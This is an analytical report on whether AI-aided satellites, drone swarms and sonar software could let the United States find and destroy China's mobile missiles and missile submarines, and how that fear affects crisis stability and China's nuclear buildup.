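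The 2026 war with Iran involved a hunt for real hidden weapons, in the 90-second cycles that Singer mentions. At 60 km/h, a truck covers 1.5 kilometers in that time, so the search area is about seven square kilometers. Moving therefore gives a launcher little protection once enemy drones are nearby. The war is a much weaker guide to how drones would reach China's interior and survive there, because Chinese air defenses are far stronger than Iran's. None of these cases shows software following a Chinese nuclear launcher.

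### Satellite constellations

A satellite in low orbit sees a given road for only a few minutes per pass, and a crew that knows its orbit can hide until it has gone. Suppose each satellite gets two useful looks at a place per day. One satellite leaves gaps of 12 hours, in which a launcher could drive 720 kilometers. With 24 evenly spaced satellites the gap is 30 minutes, and with 48 it is 15. Doubling the number of satellites halves the gap and so cuts the search area to a quarter, as halving any other delay would. That many satellites would also send back far more images than people could examine, so the attacker would need AI to analyze them.

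Chinese concern about large constellations has centered on Starlink, SpaceX's communications network. Jiang Tianjiao, Ding's co-author, writes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2025), a paper for the Seoul-based Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, that the United States could quickly turn Starlink to military communications and intelligence in a crisis. He compares the 40,000 satellites that Starlink plans with fewer than 1,000 Chinese satellites in orbit, and says that Starlink satellites have repeatedly approached China's space station. He also worries that future Starlink satellites could carry interceptors for the Golden Dome missile-defense plan, or lasers and jammers that could disable Chinese satellites without anyone being able to prove who did it.

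A communications network like Starlink could help hunt missile trucks by carrying images and orders faster, which would shorten the delay after a sighting. Jiang doesn't claim that Starlink tracks the trucks. Finding them would take satellites with cameras or radar, which a government could also launch in large numbers.

The Chinese government shares part of the complaint. Its arms-control white paper of 27 November 2025 opposes using commercial satellites to intervene in other countries' armed conflicts, and says that military uses of space, cyberspace and AI are bringing new shocks to global strategic stability. The white paper is official and so carries more authority than Jiang's paper, but the passages Jiang cites discuss these technologies in general, not the tracking of launchers.

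Jiang also points to an American strategy, known as "left of launch", that would make finding missile trucks less important. The United States would try to disable missiles before they are fired, either by attacking them electronically or by cutting their command links. Even a well-hidden crew couldn't retaliate if the order never reached it. Jiang also warns that attacks on satellites or their ground stations could compromise nuclear command systems.

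### How many launchers an attacker would have to find

Whether better tracking would ruin China's deterrent depends on how many missiles have to survive. Wu Riqiang of Renmin University in Beijing has long argued that very few need to. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, he writes that China's deterrent relies on "first strike uncertainty", meaning that an enemy can't be confident of destroying every Chinese weapon. He adds that this works only if the uncertainty is high enough.

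Wu later quantified the idea in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), using a simplified nuclear exchange model, which calculates what one country could fire back after the other had struck first. He applied it to a hypothetical Soviet attack on China in 1984 and hypothetical American attacks in 2000 and 2010. In the model, Chinese retaliation was far from assured in all three cases. Many strategists hold that a country must be certain it can retaliate if it wants to deter a nuclear attack, but Wu concludes that China has worked to a much lower standard.

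A model like this depends on assumptions, such as how many launchers have left their bases, how often the attacker finds them and how accurate the attacking weapons are. Outsiders can't check most of these values for Chinese forces, which is one reason to trust the general result more than any exact figure. It is also possible that Moscow and Washington refrained from attacking China because they had no wish to, rather than because they feared retaliation. In that case, the peace is little evidence of how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack.

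When Wu (2019) presented the model in a talk at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, he attributed the weak result to Chinese leaders putting political control of the weapons ahead of survivability and trusting in the nuclear taboo, the strong worldwide feeling against using nuclear weapons. He thought either side could gain an advantage in some respects in the future competition between American offense and Chinese defense. But given China's economic and technical capacity, he considered it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level.

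China's buildup since 2020 has so far supported Wu's argument. According to the Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), China's forces are also becoming more diverse and survivable, and in September 2025 China paraded land-, sea- and air-based nuclear weapons together for the first time. But Wu's latest argument predates most of the AI that Chinese writers now worry about.

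The more mobile missiles China has, the harder it is to destroy them all. Suppose that all of its roughly 132 long-range mobile missiles have left their bases and that an attacker has the same, independent chance of destroying each one. The attacker would need a 99.5% chance against each launcher to have even a 50% chance of destroying them all. Against 20 launchers, it would need about 96.6%. An attacker that destroyed 90% of the 132 would still leave about 13, which could be enough to deter on Wu's standard. An American planner interested in damage limitation might nevertheless count that as a success, particularly if missile defenses could intercept some of the rest.

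The calculation probably makes the defender look safer than it is, because the chances of finding each launcher are not independent. If AI uncovered a weakness common to the whole force, such as a radio signal that every launcher sends or a habit that every crew shares, the attacker might find nearly all the launchers on the same day. Varying equipment and routines would protect China against this better than adding more launchers of the same kind.

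### Drone swarms

An attacker who finds the launchers also needs weapons that can destroy them. Zhang Yan, a scholar at the PLA National Defense University, argued in 2018 that precise long-range conventional weapons could threaten an enemy's nuclear forces, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The *PLA Daily* opinion piece of July 2021 extended the argument to drone swarms, large groups of cheap drones that coordinate their own movements. Its author warned that swarms could get through several layers of air defense and strike first against missile launchers, command facilities and early-warning systems. The attacker could then destroy China without fear of nuclear retaliation, which the author called "unilaterally assured destruction".

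Jia and Wang had argued against this kind of warning a few months earlier, in response to articles including Johnson (2020), *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the non-nuclear weapons and AI advances that most threaten nuclear stability. They argue that drones with conventional explosives can't destroy a hardened silo, and that even nuclear-armed drones would do the job less well than ballistic missiles, partly because drones have a shorter range. They also argue that drones would struggle to find and hit every launcher hidden in mountain tunnels deep inside a large country.

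Distance would make it hard for small drones to hunt mobile launchers deep inside China. The silo field at Yumen is more than 1,500 kilometers from the nearest coast. A small drone flying at 200 km/h would need over seven hours to get there, during which a mobile launcher could drive more than 400 kilometers. Jia and Wang quote the Israeli security expert Amos Yadlin as saying that nobody can build a swarm that is cheap, light, fast, clever, long-ranged and powerful all at once. A drone that carries enough fuel to cross China has less room for explosives and costs more, so the attacker can afford fewer of them.

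An attacker might avoid the long flight by releasing small drones from aircraft or missiles close to the targets, or by having agents smuggle them into the country. In June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia, and damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. The bombers were in the open at known airfields, so the attack weakens Jia and Wang's argument about range more than their argument about launchers in tunnels.

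Drone swarms could also search for launchers. If each drone can check ten square kilometers in the time available, 70 drones could cover the 700 square kilometers in which a launcher might be after 15 minutes. The drones wouldn't need to carry explosives, since a missile could strike the launcher once one of them found it. Jia and Wang describe swarms as networks of sensors in conventional battles, but they don't consider this use against nuclear forces in any detail.

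A larger gap in Jia and Wang's article is that its case for the survival of nuclear forces covers silos, trucks and submarines but leaves out the systems that warn and command them. They expect swarms to become very good at destroying the "key nodes" of a conventional force, including command centers, bases and radar stations, and they think this will strengthen conventional deterrence between China and the United States. The *PLA Daily* author feared attacks on the same kinds of facilities, because nuclear forces need radars and command posts too. Near the end, Jia and Wang do recognize that mixing conventional and nuclear forces could cause accidental escalation.

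One piece of their evidence is also out of date. They cited a SIPRI estimate of 290 Chinese warheads in 2019 and took the small number as a sign of how China judged the survivability of its weapons. The arsenal has since more than doubled, so its size is no longer evidence that Chinese leaders are confident in their mobile missiles. The growth doesn't prove that they lost confidence, since they could have had other reasons to build more warheads.

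Jia and Wang said that they were judging the AI of 2020 and that a sudden leap was possible. Much of their argument would hold even after such a leap, because Yumen would still be far from the sea and cameras still could not see through mountains. Better software would most endanger launchers on open roads, which sensors can see and which depend on the enemy being slow to notice them. Jia and Wang make a similar argument about missile submarines, saying that too few underwater drones would have to search too much ocean.

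## Using AI to find missile submarines

China built missile submarines largely because its admirals expected an enemy to destroy most of the missiles on land. Admiral Liu Huaqing, vice chairman of the Central Military Commission from 1989 to 1998, once estimated that fewer than 10% of China's land-based missiles would survive a large nuclear first strike, and he thought missiles on submarines would preserve the ability to retaliate. Tong Zhao quotes him in *Tides of Change* (Carnegie Endowment, 2018) and adds that other Chinese naval experts gave a similar figure in 2011. China has far more missiles on land now, but the submarines are still useful as a reserve only if an enemy can't find them.

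### How navies find submarines

Light and radar waves fade quickly in seawater, while sound can travel a long way, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound, as Asia Times explains. Passive sonar only listens for noise from the submarine, such as its propeller, pumps or reactor machinery. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. It works even against a silent submarine, but the pulse reveals the hunter's position to anyone nearby.

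By the time a submarine's sound reaches an underwater microphone, or hydrophone, it is often weaker than the surrounding noise of waves, ships and animals. To pick it out, navies connect many hydrophones in an array. Software shifts the recordings by fractions of a second so that sound from one direction adds up while random noise partly cancels. Listening for longer also helps, because a submarine's pumps hum at a steady pitch, unlike the sea. Navies fix arrays to the seabed, tow them behind ships, and drop hydrophones from aircraft in floating buoys.

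Submarines leave other traces, but these are hard to detect from a distance. A steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but a low-flying aircraft can sense this from about a kilometer away at best, so magnetic sensors are better for confirming a contact than for searching a whole sea. A moving submarine also disturbs the water above it, and its sound makes tiny ripples on the surface.

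The distance at which a submarine can be heard depends heavily on how loud it is. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its strength falls with the square of the distance, so a submarine that puts out a hundred times as much sound power can be heard from ten times as far away. This is only a rough rule, because real oceans bend, trap and absorb sound.

### Why Chinese submarines are easier to track

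In 2009 the US Office of Naval Intelligence judged China's Type 094 missile submarine to be noisier than the Delta III, which the Soviet Union developed in the 1970s. Wu (2011), in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, concluded that the Type 094 was vulnerable even in shallow water and that China urgently needed to make it quieter. Using open sources, he estimated that it was significantly louder at low frequencies than the later Delta IV, which is louder than the American Ohio class.

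Zhao gives reasons why the submarine could be even easier to hear than Wu calculated. Wu assumed it would move at 4–8 knots over the shallow, noisy shelf of the northern South China Sea. In the quieter deep ocean, a hunter could hear the same submarine from farther away. Some Chinese experts also say missile submarines patrol at 15 or 16 knots. Above about 8 to 10 knots, a propeller starts to make bubbles that collapse noisily.

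Later boats may be quieter. Photographs show changes so large that some Chinese analysts call the newer version the 094A. But Zhao thinks the big missile compartment and the many flood openings in the casing make it very hard to get this design really quiet. If the hundredfold difference in the 2016 estimate refers to sound power, a hunter could hear the first boats from about ten times as far away as it could hear the quietest American or Russian ones. Little public information exists about the noise of any Chinese missile submarine, so all these figures are uncertain.

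China is also at a geographic disadvantage. Its missile submarines have to reach the open ocean through gaps in the first island chain, such as the Miyako Strait near Okinawa and the Bashi Channel between Taiwan and the Philippines, which the United States and its partners watch closely. American missile submarines leave from Washington state and Georgia without passing an unfriendly coast. In 2004, American, Japanese and Taiwanese forces reportedly tracked an old Chinese attack submarine, a type that hunts ships and other submarines, on its way home from the Pacific. In January 2018, Japan reportedly detected a newer attack submarine underwater near the disputed Diaoyu/Senkaku Islands. Zhao says this newer type may be about as noisy as the Type 094. Neither case shows how many Chinese submarines have passed through undetected.

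### Guarded home waters or the open Pacific

Chinese strategists have discussed sending the submarines to patrol the open Pacific alone, as American boats do, or keeping them in a "bastion", an area near home where friendly ships and aircraft guard them.

Zhao found that Chinese experts generally thought a bastion in parts of the South China Sea was reasonable. The northern and central parts are deep enough for large submarines, layers of different temperature and saltiness disrupt sound, and merchant ships add noise that helps a submarine hide. Aircraft and ships based on Hainan and on China's artificial islands could protect the area. The submarines wouldn't have to travel far to patrol and would be easier to communicate with. Although Wu considered the Type 094 vulnerable even in shallow water, Zhao thought it had a good chance of operating fairly safely near the coast, especially with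 protection.

However, the noise that hides Chinese submarines also hides American ones. The Soviet Union put its bastions in isolated waters such as the Sea of Okhotsk. By contrast, about half of the world's merchant ships pass through the South China Sea, and several other countries have navies there. A missile fired from a known area may also be easier to intercept. Wu expected missiles launched from Chinese coastal waters to face three layers of American missile defense from 2018 onward.

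In the Pacific, submarines would have more room to hide and could fire from unexpected directions. But a submarine that travels fast enough to get there in a reasonable time makes more noise. Some Chinese analysts proposed escorting the submarines through the island chain with two groups of at least four warships each. Because only about a third of the ships would be on patrol at any time, Zhao calculates that China would need at least 24 destroyers and frigates, about a third of those it had in 2018.

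When Zhao wrote, China's submarines carried the JL-2, whose range of about 7,200 kilometers was too short to reach the continental United States from Chinese waters. He expected China to send the submarines into the Pacific in a serious crisis. The newer JL-3 can reach the American northwest from China's northern waters, but these are shallow, and Zhao considers the Yellow Sea less than ideal for nuclear submarines. Submarines could hide better in the South China Sea, but it is too far away for the JL-3 to reach the continental United States.

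Kristensen and colleagues still expect China to choose the bastion in a war, while the evidence on its peacetime patrols is mixed.

### What AI could add to the hunt

Ding and Jiang warn that surveillance strengthened by AI could make Chinese missile submarines and missile bases easier to discover, locate and destroy. They make the claim in one sentence and don't explain how it would work underwater. Other sources describe software that is better at detecting the sounds of submarines, and cheap drones that put more acoustic sensors in the water.

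A neural network trained on sonar recordings can learn the sound of a submarine's machinery and look for it in noise where a person would hear nothing. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies said to threaten submarines with exposure and found that only this one can improve detection. He considers the improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

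Under the spreading rule, better software might help only gradually. If AI lets a sonar pick out a signal half as strong as before, the sonar can hear a submarine from about 1.4 times as far away, and each sensor covers twice the area. An American navy that needed 10,000 sensors before would still need 5,000. Shipbuilders can also cancel this gain by halving the submarine's noise.

Jia and Wang doubt that AI threatens nuclear forces, but they give a good example of how it could speed up a submarine hunt. In an American exercise in October 2017, sonar buoys sent their signals to an MQ-9 drone, which passed them to a ground station. An algorithm there used the signals to write a search plan and sent it back to the drone. Jia and Wang concluded that such a system could patrol a larger area without a break, and faster than a crewed aircraft. The system still depended on the buoys being in the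 right part of the sea.

Fixed underwater sensors have long left large areas that submarines can cross mostly unnoticed, according to CSIS's *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection*. Underwater drones can move, so they could place sensors in more parts of the sea. Richter reported in his survey for the Jamestown Foundation that Chinese analysts expect countries to build the drones cheaply and place many of them at straits that missile submarines must pass through. Once a drone had identified a submarine, AI could help other drones follow it, attack it or keep it out of certain areas.

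According to Richter, a scholar at the University of International Relations in Beijing wrote in the journal *Theory and Practice of International Relations* in December 2024 that Chinese researchers are studying AI's effect on missile submarines because China has fewer of them than other nuclear powers and they all perform worse. The article has no official weight, but its point about numbers is strong. An enemy following two missile submarines would leave twelve others untracked in the American fleet but only four in China's, some of which are usually in port.

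American plans add to the worry. The US Navy's 2004 plan for underwater drones included a mission to "hold at risk" enemy submarines by monitoring all those that leave a port or pass through a strait. In 2009, RAND researchers working for the Navy studied how to do this, using China's submarine base at Jianggezhuang, on the Yellow Sea, as their hypothetical case. They concluded that a drone moving at half a knot could form an effective barrier outside such a port even if it could recognize a submarine only from about 230 meters away. Science and Technology Daily (2025), a newspaper under China's science ministry, reported that a US Navy drone squadron received its first Orca, a very large underwater drone, on 21 November 2024.

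### A strait and an ocean

Jia and Wang object that there would be too few drones to search so much ocean. This doesn't rule out the fear that drones could watch a strait, which is a far smaller area.

Suppose a drone can detect a submarine by sound from up to 5 kilometers away. Each drone then covers a 10-kilometer stretch of a line, so 25 drones could span the Miyako Strait, which is roughly 250 kilometers wide. In open sea, each drone covers a circle of about 79 square kilometers, so a million square kilometers would take nearly 13,000 drones, plus more to fill the gaps between circles. The South China Sea is more than three times that size.

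The answer depends heavily on how far away a drone can hear its target. The table repeats the calculation with RAND's 230 meters and with 50 kilometers, the distance at which the same drone could hear a submarine with a hundred times the sound power.

| Distance at which a drone detects the submarine | Drones for a 250 km strait | Drones for a million square km of sea |
|---|---|---|
| 230 m | about 540 | about 6 million |
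| 5 km | 25 | about 12,700 |
| 50 km | 3 | about 130 |

The last row is optimistic about the hunter's chances, since a small drone can't carry the long arrays needed for distant detection. Still, it shows that quieter submarines would protect China better than a shortage of enemy drones. A very noisy submarine would be in some danger even in the open ocean, while one so quiet that a drone must almost touch it to detect it could cross a strait through a thin barrier of drones.

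The example leaves out endurance. If each drone spends two-thirds of its time traveling, recharging or under repair, covering the strait takes 75 drones and covering the million square kilometers takes about 38,000. The Kuroshio, the strong ocean current that runs past Taiwan, can flow at more than two knots, so a drone that moves at half a knot would drift away unless it anchored itself to the seabed.

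It also assumes that every alarm is real. If each drone reported one false contact a day, such as a whale or a fishing boat, the drones in the strait would produce 25 a day, and a few patrol aircraft might be able to check them all. Those in the open sea would produce nearly 13,000. AI could filter out some of these false contacts. Submerged drones also have trouble reporting contacts quickly, because radio barely works underwater. They have to surface, use a cable or send sound signals that others may hear.

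After a submarine is detected, someone has to follow it. Otherwise, a submarine heading into the Pacific at 8 knots could be anywhere in a half-circle of about 200,000 square kilometers a day later. Finding it again would take about 2,500 drones, each able to detect it from 5 kilometers away. A small drone would struggle to follow it for long, because doubling the drone's speed takes roughly eight times the power and cuts the distance its battery can cover to about a quarter. Larger vessels can keep up. Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American surface ship that came out of a program for trailing submarines, can reportedly sail 10,000 nautical miles at 12 knots, which takes about 35 days. But it stays on the surface, where Chinese forces could sink it in a war.

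China could also interfere with the drones, and it has captured foreign underwater drones near Hainan. Zhao describes Chinese proposals for drones that imitate a missile submarine's sound and lead hunters away from the real one, or into a trap. A submarine could also cross a strait beneath a noisy merchant ship. In peacetime, though, a barrier would be useful even if it only recorded each submarine as it left. The enemy would know how many were in the Pacific and could collect recordings of their sounds to train its software.

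The strait figures don't apply to a submarine that stays in a bastion. Watching a bastion of 100,000 square kilometers would take about 1,300 drones with a detection range of 5 kilometers, and Chinese patrols would be looking for them. An enemy would probably prefer to wait outside the base, as in RAND's example, and use attack submarines to follow whatever came out. Chinese fears about straits therefore apply more to the open-Pacific patrols that China wants in the long run than to the way it probably uses its submarines now.

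### Chinese laboratories hunt submarines too

China is also working hard to find other countries' submarines. In early 2010 it completed a network of fiber-optic hydrophones connected to the shore, under a state program for advanced technology. In May 2017 Chinese state media announced a plan to spend more than 2 billion renminbi (about $300 million) over five years on underwater surveillance in the South and East China Seas.

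Some newer research is more ambitious. Ding and Jiang cite a 2023 paper in a Chinese radar journal about using terahertz radar, which works at very high frequencies, to detect the tiny movements that underwater sound causes on the sea surface. They also cite a report from that year that scientists had tested such a device small enough to fit on a drone. Wind and waves move the surface far more than a distant submarine does, so success in calm conditions would be little evidence that the device could work in a Pacific storm.

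A 2025 Chinese study described an AI system that could reportedly detect 95% of submarines. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) suggested that the claim might be psychological warfare, and Army Recognition, a defense trade site, noted that the system's performance outside controlled experiments was uncertain. The 95% figure also doesn't show how many false alarms the system would raise.

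*Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* (Baker, 2024) argued that American policymakers must consider a day when sensors are everywhere and the US missile submarine fleet is vulnerable. China's present sensor networks are a limited threat to that fleet because they cover waters near China, where American missile submarines have no need to go. They are much more dangerous to the American attack submarines that might follow Chinese missile submarines.

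Many Chinese analysts have long called for better ways to detect enemy attack submarines, which they consider the gravest threat to China's own deterrent. A missile submarine could also send out small, quiet drones to listen for hunters and warn it early enough to escape. Science and Technology Daily claimed that Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon drone had used AI to learn, through millions of simulated encounters, how to evade anti-submarine defenses, for example by slowing down to make less noise. Outsiders can't check this claim.

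Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, likewise writes that better sensing, autonomy and communication can protect missile submarines as well as threaten them. Most of the Chinese experts Zhao studied did not think drones would inherently favor the side hunting submarines. They expected the result to depend on who invested more and used the technology better, which gave them a reason to want China to spend more. Some acknowledged that China was behind. Xu Yuru, a leading Chinese expert on uncrewed vessels, said in 2008 that China clearly lagged in underwater navigation, detection and communication.

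Zhao reports that China thinks the United States and its allies should not hunt Chinese missile submarines, because this would weaken confidence in China's ability to retaliate. Chinese writers rarely apply this rule to China. China could build the drone barriers in Richter's summary, since cheap production would let it deploy many drones at straits. Ding and Jiang list China's progress in anti-submarine warfare among new capabilities for weakening a rival's nuclear surveillance, command and strike forces. They present this as a response to American AI and don't say that American missile submarines are the target. But a rival's nuclear strike forces include its missile submarines, so an American reader could fairly see in that passage the same threat that Ding and Jiang see in the United States.

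## How fear for the deterrent affects a crisis and the arsenal

Finding a missile truck or a submarine makes a crisis more dangerous only if someone has a reason to attack it. Ding and Jiang argue that AI would give the United States that reason. They also expect China to arm itself in response, so that American military AI would damage both crisis stability and arms-race stability.

### The case for striking first

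Ding and Jiang expect AI to give American nuclear weapons, and the aircraft that carry them, better guidance, longer endurance and faster decisions, so that more get past Chinese defenses. One of their examples is the B-21, a new stealth bomber that can carry nuclear weapons. They write that it will come in versions with and without a pilot, and they don't rule out a nuclear strike by a bomber with nobody on board.

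AI would also expose Chinese missile bases and submarines to those weapons and strengthen the defenses that China's remaining missiles would have to get past. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops American interceptors, is adding machine learning to testing, tracking and telling targets apart. Another system, Pathfinder, sorts data from the radars that watch the northern approaches to North America.

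If all this worked, an American president could believe that a first strike would destroy most Chinese missiles and that interceptors would stop the few that China fired back. Ding and Jiang conclude that the balance between attack and defense would tilt toward the United States. They adopt the American scholar Stephen Van Evera's view that war is more likely when attackers have the advantage.

The steps reinforce one another. An accurate bomb is useless against a truck that nobody can find. A few dozen interceptors would hardly affect a full Chinese salvo, but they might stop most of a dozen missiles. An improvement that looks minor to its engineers can therefore worry Chinese planners, who have to consider all the improvements together.

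The examples are weaker than the reasoning. Ding and Jiang mention a 2021 test in which an uncrewed tanker refueled an F/A-18F, a carrier-based fighter, but American carriers have not carried nuclear weapons since the early 1990s. Pathfinder has tracked small drones, and the military wants it to help with bombers and cruise missiles. Ding and Jiang don't claim that it works against long-range ballistic missiles, the core of China's deterrent. They also describe new components that time the explosion of American warheads more precisely, so they do more damage. These components may be the most serious threat to silos on their list, but Ding and Jiang don't say what AI has to do with them.

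Most of the reasoning behind Chinese fears for the deterrent predates AI. Chinese experts whom Cunningham and Fravel interviewed in Beijing in 2014 worried that the United States could eliminate China's deterrent by combining accurate intelligence, a disarming strike with conventional or nuclear weapons, and missile defenses to stop whatever survived. Most of them doubted that such a strike was possible, because the United States didn't know where China's mobile and hidden missiles were. AI matters to the argument mainly because it might help the United States find them.

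### Why a small arsenal is sensitive

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, each with one warhead, and an enemy strikes first. The table assumes that the enemy's defenses stop half of the missiles the country fires back.

| Launchers before the strike | Share that the strike destroys | Missiles left | Missiles that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 95% | 10 | 5 |
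| 1,000 | 95% | 50 | 25 |

If the strike destroys 95% of the launchers instead of 90%, half as many missiles survive, and the country has to double its launchers to land five again. Better defenses have the same effect: if interceptors stop three-quarters of the missiles instead of half, only 2.5 get through even when the strike destroys just 90%. If the strike and the defenses both improve this much, the country needs 400 launchers to land five missiles. A country with 1,000 launchers can wait and see how well the new technology works.

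The table also favors the small force because it assumes that defenses stop the same share however many missiles arrive. But the defender has a limited number of interceptors. If it has 20, each with an even chance of hitting, it can fire two at each of ten missiles, and on average 2.5 get through. Against 40 missiles, it can fire at only half of them, and on average 30 get through. Four times as many surviving missiles therefore result in twelve times as many landing, which gives a government worried about missile defense a strong reason to build more.

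How many missiles must get through to deter an attack is a matter of judgment. One expert told Cunningham and Fravel that at least ten would have to penetrate American defenses, while Wu thought that the mere chance of retaliation had been enough for decades. In 2015 Cunningham and Fravel estimated that about 83 Chinese warheads could reach the United States. If an attack destroyed 95% of them and defenses stopped half of the rest, about two would land. Kristensen and colleagues now assign 409 warheads to China's land-based long-range missiles, of which about ten would land on the same assumptions. The comparison also assumes that crews have already collected their warheads from storage, and that missiles in silos, whose positions an attacker knows, are as likely to survive as missiles on trucks.

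### "Use it or lose it"

In the volume by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian looks at the same danger from the weaker country's side. He writes that better reconnaissance and strike systems could make disarming a rival "both a possibility and a temptation." A weaker country that doubted whether its forces would survive could "in theory" face a "use it or lose it" dilemma. He doesn't name China, but it is the only country that fits, because the chapter is about China and the United States.

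This is a change from 2014. None of the experts in Cunningham and Fravel's interviews thought that American missile defenses, fast conventional weapons or better sensors would give China more reason to use nuclear weapons first. Cunningham and Fravel suspected that the experts were confident because they assumed missile defenses would stay imperfect.

Firing nuclear weapons for fear of losing them would break China's policy of no first use. That fear is also a poor reason to fire, because a Chinese first strike couldn't destroy the many American warheads on submarines. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a one-in-five chance that the Americans will attack tonight. Waiting would probably avoid nuclear war, while firing would make it certain, and the only gain would be that more Chinese missiles would land.

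The fear is more likely to push China into steps short of launching. It could send missile trucks out of their garrisons, put submarines to sea, raise its alert level or make nuclear threats. Chinese experts told Cunningham and Fravel that most of these were possible responses to threats against the nuclear force. The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* acknowledged that such preparations could push an opponent to escalate. An American commander who has read about "use it or lose it" and sees the trucks leaving may conclude that Beijing is about to launch, even if nobody there intends to.

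Some in the Chinese military seem to think the no-first-use pledge restricts only the use of nuclear weapons, not threats to use them. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, describes military writings from the mid-2000s about temporarily "lowering the nuclear coercion threshold" in a crisis to deter major conventional attacks. He considers it fairly unlikely that China would openly break its pledge, even if it were losing a war over Taiwan, but thinks bold and ambiguous nuclear signals are increasingly likely.

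Qi proposes that the United States and China promise each other not to use nuclear weapons first. The United States has never made such a promise. It would help most if each government believed the other, but it would not change what American sensors can find. China would also have to keep worrying about conventional weapons, which a no-first-use agreement doesn't cover.

Chinese strategists also worry about the speed of American decisions. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI could cut the American nuclear decision process from the usual 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). The article summarizes a *New York Times* review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. A faster decision would help the United States hit a missile truck before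 it drove away. It would shorten China's warning time by less than the time saved, because the warning begins when the missiles take off and their flight would take as long as before.

### A strike on a base with both kinds of missile

Conventional war makes the problem harder. In a war between China and the United States over Taiwan, American bombers might attack a Chinese brigade that is firing conventional missiles at American airfields. The regional headquarters above that brigade also commands nuclear brigades. Beijing would learn that its missile units were under attack and that some communication lines were down.

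According to Cunningham and Fravel, in 2015 most of China's regional missile "bases" commanded both nuclear and conventional brigades. But the brigades were in different places, with one possible exception in Xinjiang, and nuclear orders bypassed the commanders who usually directed the conventional brigades. The two kinds of brigade may have shared units that transported warheads and ran communications. The nuclear forces had reserve command posts, several kinds of radio and cable link, and teams of officers who would carry orders by hand if everything else failed. If this account is right, bombing a conventional brigade would frighten Beijing but do little damage to the deterrent.

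The dual-use DF-26 missile has made that picture less reassuring. If the United States destroyed ten of its roughly 300 launchers at random, and one in three had a nuclear role, the chance of hitting at least one nuclear launcher would be about 98%. China could lower the risk by keeping its nuclear crews away from the fighting, but outsiders don't know whether it does. The DF-26 can't reach the continental United States, so losing some would leave the long-range force intact, but leaders in Beijing wouldn't know whether the long-range missiles would be attacked next.

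It is unclear what China would do. Experts told Cunningham and Fravel that the government had decided how it would respond but would not say. Some thought China might retaliate with nuclear weapons if a conventional attack had effects like those of a nuclear one, for example by destroying its ability to retaliate. They were less sure about an attack on command posts, because command posts vary so much in importance.

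One of those experts described a scenario in which the United States destroys a Chinese nuclear missile, claims to have mistaken it for a conventional one, and does this repeatedly until little of the deterrent is left. AI would make the excuse more believable, because software does misclassify things, and harder to check, because China could not examine the program.

### What China has built in reply

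Ding and Jiang say that American military AI "forces" China to make up for its weaknesses. They describe a push for missiles that are more mobile, easier to hide and better at getting through defenses, such as the DF-41, which travels on a truck and can carry several warheads. In the calculation above, if each of the 100 missiles carried three warheads, 7.5 warheads would land after a strike that destroyed 95% of the missiles. Chinese military institutes are also studying how AI could help hypersonic weapons and ballistic missiles get around defenses, according to La Nouvelle Tribune.

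Putting several warheads on one silo-based missile can make striking first more attractive, because an attacker can use two warheads on the silo to destroy three. Zhao reports that some senior Chinese civilian experts raised this concern before falling silent.

The better early warning that Ding and Jiang want from AI would also help China launch on warning. The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* argued that this was compatible with no first use, because China would fire only after nuclear missiles were on their way. Several experts told Cunningham and Fravel that launching on warning would violate the pledge. One objected on practical grounds that China had too few missiles to fire them in one salvo, that its radars would detect an attack late, and that it couldn't know whether an incoming warhead was nuclear until it landed. The first two objections are now much weaker because China has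 more missiles and warning satellites. The third still holds, particularly if the United States fields more long-range conventional missiles.

Cunningham and Fravel thought launch on warning would also require the Central Military Commission to give the missile brigades launch authority in advance. This would be a large change for a leadership that has always kept nuclear weapons under tight central control.

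Because of the risk of accidents, Ding and Jiang suggest that China could urge nuclear-armed states to give up launch on warning. They don't mention that China itself appears to be moving toward it. Zhao also describes growing Chinese interest in a similar posture.

China is also developing weapons against the sensors and links that an American first strike would depend on. Ding and Jiang list progress in electronic warfare, armed drones and lasers. In October 2026 the US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that China has ground-based lasers able to disrupt or damage satellites in low orbit, according to The Vanguard USA's *DIA says China could field orbital directed-energy weapons*. The agency said that by the late 2020s China may have lasers in space and stronger ground-based ones that can threaten satellites in higher orbits.

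An hour without a camera overhead would help a truck crew a lot, since it could drive 60 kilometers in that time. But the United States keeps the satellites that warn of missile launches in higher orbits, and if those failed in a crisis, American officers might suspect that a Chinese nuclear attack was coming. The agency also thinks that China wants anti-satellite weapons to keep outside powers out of a regional war, which has little to do with protecting missiles. It counts more than 510 Chinese reconnaissance satellites and says that those in low orbit can photograph any place on Earth within 30 minutes, which helps China follow American aircraft carriers. The Vanguard USA gives no sign that the agency connects any of this to China's fear of a first strike.

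### Why reassurance is difficult

Ding and Jiang have a second reason to expect an arms race. Drawing on Li's textbook, they write that governments arm against the threat they perceive, which can be larger than the actual threat. A rival can reduce the perceived threat by showing that its intentions are defensive or by letting others inspect its weapons. AI makes both harder. China can't tell from an American interceptor system's software whether the system is purely defensive, and its radars could also support an attack.

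Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on missile silos, which are easy to count from space, because software can run on ordinary computers in an ordinary data center. An inspector who studied a drone's steering program would not know which version was running a few days later. Private companies also write much of the software, so more parties would have to agree to any limit. These are good arguments. A weaker one is that AI systems may deliberately hide what they can do because engineers make them "robust". Robustness only means that a system keeps working in unfamiliar or hostile conditions.

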